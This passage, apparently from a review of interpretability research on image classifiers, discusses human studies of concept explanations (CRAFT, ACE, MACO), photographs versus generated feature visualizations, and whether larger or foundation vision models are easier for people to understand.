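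Changing the coefficient tests how the network uses the concept. In the penultimate layer, one can rank all 1,000 classes without a picture, using wₖ·Wⱼ, the effect of one unit of concept j on the logit of class k. If the "saw blade" vector raised "cleaver" and "letter opener" as much as "chain saw", the network would be treating it as evidence for blades in general. This test must be combined with a test of what activates the concept to establish its name, since a concept that responds to sawdust might also raise "chain saw". For the bee, removing a direction for green from the activations would test whether the label depends on that direction, which FLUENT's rule can't show.

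### Features without a human name

Training rewards a network for correct answers, whether or not people have words for the features it uses. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts in DINOv2 that were active only in its registers, extra lists of numbers that belong to no patch. Some responded to motion blur, lighting or lens distortion, which have names but can't be shown by a crop of an object. The researchers had to invent a name for the Elsewhere concept, and a mixture of shadow, texture and perspective may never get one.

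An explanation can still describe such a concept by listing the conditions under which its coefficient rises and falls, showing examples at several strengths, and giving the classes whose logits it changes. Anyone who adds a name, such as "green vegetation", can report how well it predicts the coefficient, so that users know the name is approximate. For some concepts, "concept 17" with a good set of examples is more accurate than any word, although it is much harder to remember or discuss.

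## Do the explanations help people understand the model?

People need longer to study a set of concepts than to look at a heat map, so concepts are worth the trouble only if people learn more from them. Fel and colleagues tested this for CRAFT on the utility benchmark, where heat maps had helped people predict a classifier of huskies and wolves but not one that confuses kit foxes with red foxes. One group saw CRAFT's concepts with a concept attribution map for each picture. Another saw the concepts without the maps, and another saw ACE's concepts. A utility of 1 means that people did no better than those without an explanation. The group sizes are in brackets:

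| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 (32 people) | 1.15 (32) | 0.87 (22) |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 1.38 (22) | 1.12 (31) | 0.88 (26) |
| ACE | 1.15 (22) | 1.05 (24) | 0.78 (31) |
| Best heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The paper reports 84 participants for the huskies and wolves task, but its group sizes add up to 76. The totals match for the other two tasks.

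CRAFT did best with huskies and wolves. People who studied its explanations predicted the classifier's answer 94% of the time on average, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM and 62% without an explanation. They reached 91% after the first five examples. Without the concept maps, the average was 85%. So in this task, learning what the network detects helped about as much as learning where in the image it detects it, and people did best when they learned both.

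CRAFT's crops come from many pictures, so the CRAFT group probably saw more examples of snow and grass than the heat-map groups did. That can't fully account for its results, because ACE also shows pieces of many pictures and its group did worse than the Grad-CAM group.

CRAFT's lead on the leaves is too small to mean much. Its group averaged 86.1% and the SmoothGrad group 85.0%. Each person answered 21 questions, so the difference is about one extra correct answer for every four people. The concept maps didn't clearly help either. By the last session, people without the maps were 89.4% accurate and people with them were 85.5% accurate.

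Fel and colleagues appear to have reused the original benchmark's scores for heat maps and for people given no explanations. If so, they recruited CRAFT's participants later. They used the same screening, but the groups may still have differed in ways unrelated to the explanations. Recruitment alone could explain the one-point gap on the leaves, but is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap on the huskies.

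### The failure on the foxes

On the fox images, people were right 60% of the time without an explanation, 52% with CRAFT and 47% with ACE. Guessing would give 50%. The CRAFT group's accuracy also fell from 56.5% in the first session to 49.4% in the last.

These scores suggest that the concepts may have hurt performance. If all the answers were independent, the ACE group's deficit would be more than four times its standard error, and the CRAFT group's about two and a half times. This calculation could understate the role of chance because the answers aren't independent. People who infer the same wrong rule from the same examples will get the same questions wrong.

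An accurate explanation could do harm by teaching people to recognise the animal. If the crops draw attention to the ears, for example, a participant may learn to tell the two species apart by them. On this benchmark, someone who always names the right species scores only about 50%, close to the scores of the CRAFT and ACE groups. People without explanations may have paid more attention to the background or the lighting, which could be better clues to the network's mistakes. If this guess is right, the CRAFT group should have done well on pictures the network classified correctly and badly on the others. Splitting the scores this way would be an easy check.

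CRAFT's ranking is also poorly suited to this task, because a concept that raises the logits of both fox classes can rank high without helping the network choose between them. If the ears are such a concept and pale fur decides the answer, people who focus on the top concepts will mostly study what the two classes share.

The concepts may also contain the right information, but people can't see it in the crops. One could test this by fitting a simple statistical model that predicts the network's answer from the concept coefficients. If the model predicted well on new pictures, the problem would be how the crops present the concepts. If it predicted badly, the concept bank would be missing whatever separates the two answers. Fel and colleagues say only that no method has yet beaten the baseline on the foxes and that more work is needed.

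### Whether the crops of a concept belong together

People can't learn much from a concept if its crops seem to have nothing in common. Fel and colleagues tested this separately, mainly to see whether splitting a concept at an earlier layer makes it clearer. Their 73 volunteers were 37 lay people and 36 people who work in machine learning, whom the researchers recruited through their own laboratory and company.

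In the intruder test, participants saw five crops from one class. Four came from the same concept and one from a different concept, and the task was to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Each participant did this for 15 concepts and 15 sub-concepts:

| Group | Concepts | Sub-concepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| Lay people | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

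People clearly saw a pattern in most concepts. But the experts missed the intruder in about three out of ten sets of concept crops, and anyone who named those concepts from the same crops would have had little basis for the names. The gain from splitting is small. For the experts it was 25 more correct answers out of 540, which could easily be chance, and the result for lay people is only just significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

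In the other test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group that suited it better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1% of the time and lay people 75.0% (p < 0.001 for both). This effect is larger but also easier to get, because a sub-concept is a narrower selection of crops and the factorisation put this crop there because it resembled the others. A split by colour alone might produce a similar preference. The test supports the claim that sub-concepts are more uniform, but it doesn't establish that the network uses them separately.

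Coherent crops don't guarantee a useful explanation either. In ACE's own study, people found the odd one out 99% of the time, but in a separate study ACE had the lowest utility of the three concept conditions on every task. The two studies used different networks and pictures, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, a group of crops could look uniform and have little to do with the classifier's answer.

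### Photographs or generated images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared generated images with photographs to find out whether people learn anything more from the generated ones. The study used channels of Inception-V1 and generated the images with the Fourier method. On each trial, a participant saw reference images for a channel, then two new photographs, and had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly rather than weakly.

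In the main experiment, with ten people, participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with generated images. Without references they were close to guessing. With photographs they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 people, varied how much each person saw:

| References | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
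| One strongly activating image | 73% | 65% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

Participants gained more from extra photographs than from extra generated images. A single image of either kind is a poor guide to a channel, although publications often show just one. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing channels that looked especially easy to interpret.

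An obvious objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the test pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to know how a network treats natural pictures. The test is fair for that purpose, but it is a less fair test of the earlier argument that generated images separate the cause of an activation from things that tend to accompany it. If a channel responds to fur and fur usually appears on dogs, a participant who thinks the channel detects dogs will still choose correctly between most pairs of photographs. The test would need pictures of things like a dog-coloured rug to reveal the mistake.

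### What people learned from MACO's images

Fel and colleagues tested MACO in this more demanding way. They showed participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square covered the spot where it lowered the unit's activation most, and the other covered a different object or another part of the same object. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Because the copies were nearly identical, a general impression of the scene wouldn't help.

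The researchers recruited 191 people online and analysed the answers of 174. Each person saw either MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, images made with the Fourier method, or no images at all. Everyone answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

Both versions of MACO helped significantly more than the Fourier method, which didn't differ significantly from no images. The paper reports the effects as changes in the odds of a correct answer. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without images, they work out roughly as follows:

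| Images | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Fourier method | 66% |
| MACO with the mask | 75% |
| MACO without the mask | 79% |

The starting value of 60% is only an illustration. The Fourier method may have a small benefit that the study was too small to confirm. The transparency mask gave no measurable benefit, and the group without it did slightly better.

Whether this result shows that people understood the network depends on what they needed to know to answer. All the units were logits of classes such as hot dog, broccoli and cowboy boot. A participant who recognised a hot dog in the MACO image could often answer by choosing the version in which the hot dog was visible. The word "hot dog" might have helped just as much, but no group saw the class names. In an early trial run, where the second square often covered the background, people without any explanatory images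 were right 83% of the time. Fel and colleagues sensibly moved the square to make the task harder, but the trial run shows that people can often answer correctly using common sense when the unit stands for a familiar object.

For this reason, the result doesn't carry over easily to CRAFT's concepts. A MACO image of "ski pants" has to show which aspect of the trousers matters, and nobody has a list of correct names to check it against. The study also had no group that saw ordinary photographs, so it can't show whether MACO closes the gap Borowski and colleagues found between photographs and generated images. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work favoured photographs, and recommend generated images to supplement other explanations.

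They excluded 17 people for scoring significantly below chance. This removes anyone who misunderstood the question, but it could also remove people the images misled, which would make a misleading method look better than it is.

The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. Its reactions to the covered squares may have been harder to guess, with or without an explanation. The result doesn't show that its images were the hardest to read, because the comparison includes people who saw no images and, in the preferred statistical model, the difference between networks is the same in every group.

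### Do larger networks become easier to understand?

A larger network has more channels, so it might have less need to use one channel for several features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using a version of Borowski and colleagues' task. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

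Size made no useful difference. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old. Photographs helped people more than generated images did for all seven convolutional networks. The researchers made no generated images for the other two networks, both vision transformers, because they knew of no generally accepted method. Generated images worked better for a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary ResNet50, but photographs still helped far more.

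The task behind the 80% score was easy because the test pictures came from the extreme ends of the unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two networks, this time using a strong picture from around the 99th percentile. Such a picture still activates the unit more than nearly all others do, but accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and came close to guessing with generated images.

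This is a reason for caution when naming a CRAFT concept from its top ten crops. Those crops are an even smaller fraction of the total, and the experiment suggests that people who have seen a unit's most extreme examples may not recognise merely strong ones. However, the experiment tested single channels, and a channel that contributes to several concepts may be less consistent than a well-chosen direction.

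### A newer test with sparse autoencoders

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. Participants see images that activate the unit strongly and images that activate it weakly. If the weakly activating images include a corn cob and one of the two test pictures shows corn, participants can rule out that picture without knowing what the unit responds to.

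To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, ResNet50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting the new baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

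But subtraction is only one possible correction. If people either know an answer or guess, a score of 60% means that they knew it in 20% of the trials. On this assumption, people got the answer from the strongly activating photographs in about 57% of the remaining trials for both networks. The flaw therefore doesn't show that the transformer was easier to understand. It also doesn't affect the finding that photographs are better references than generated images, since Borowski and colleagues found the same when participants saw only strongly activating images.

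Colin and colleagues used two new tasks instead of the choice between two pictures, and tested the units of sparse autoencoders instead of single channels. They compared two vision transformers trained on labels, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four foundation models, which are networks trained on broad data for general use. The foundation models were DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from pictures and text. To choose comparable features, the researchers found the three units that contributed most to each network's classification of each of 559 ImageNet pictures.

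For each unit, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate the unit, and heat maps showing which parts activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new picture. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

The score for a click compares the heat map's value at that point with its values elsewhere in the picture. A click on an average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. Suppose the average is higher than 70% of the pixels, and someone clicks on a point higher than 91% of them. The click is 21 of the 30 percentage points from the average to the top, or 0.7 of the way, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

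For the descriptions, CLIP measured how well the words matched crops from the nine photographs (plausibility), and a language model measured how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement). These are the results, with the click scores as percentages:

| Network | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
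| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Descriptions matched with the wrong features would have a plausibility of about 0.19. Every network scored above that, so people described something real in each one. ViT-B did better than all four foundation models of its size on the three measures of understanding. The networks trained on labels still did better when six other judges replaced CLIP, which is an odd choice of judge because it is also one of the networks under study. SigLIP came last when it was the judge.

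The click scores depend more on the method. When Colin and colleagues recalculated them with HSIC, a different way of making heat maps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The gap between ViT-B and the weakest foundation models remained. So there is good evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP are harder to understand than ViT-B, but weaker evidence that DINOv3 and CLIP are.

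Colin and colleagues attribute the difference to the way foundation models are trained. The choice of pictures could also contribute. The researchers selected features by their importance for ImageNet classes, and the two ViTs had presumably learned from ImageNet's labels. The ViTs' features may therefore match objects that people have names for, at least on these pictures. With medical scans or satellite photographs, the ranking might be different.

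The autoencoders are another possible cause, since a different random start gives different features. In a second run, the share of features that reappeared ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Restricting the analysis to these features changed each click score by at most 3.3 points, and the two ViTs still scored highest, so instability doesn't seem to explain the result.

The paper's title refers to the finding that more capable networks weren't easier to understand. Colin and colleagues go further and describe capability and ease of understanding as largely independent, which is hard to establish with six networks. The correlation between segmentation performance and plausibility was −0.77, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.072) but would be a strong trade-off if it held for more networks.

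Networks whose features were active in smaller regions had higher click scores (a correlation of 0.91) and more plausible descriptions (0.99). This makes sense because a small region leaves fewer candidates for what the feature could be. It may also be why DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2. Networks that group objects into broad categories as people do also scored higher. However, these two properties may be correlated, and six networks are too few to separate their effects.

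Every participant saw the same kinds of explanation, so the study compares networks and can't show how much the MACO images contributed. It does show that self-reported confidence is a poor measure of how well people understand a network. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement.
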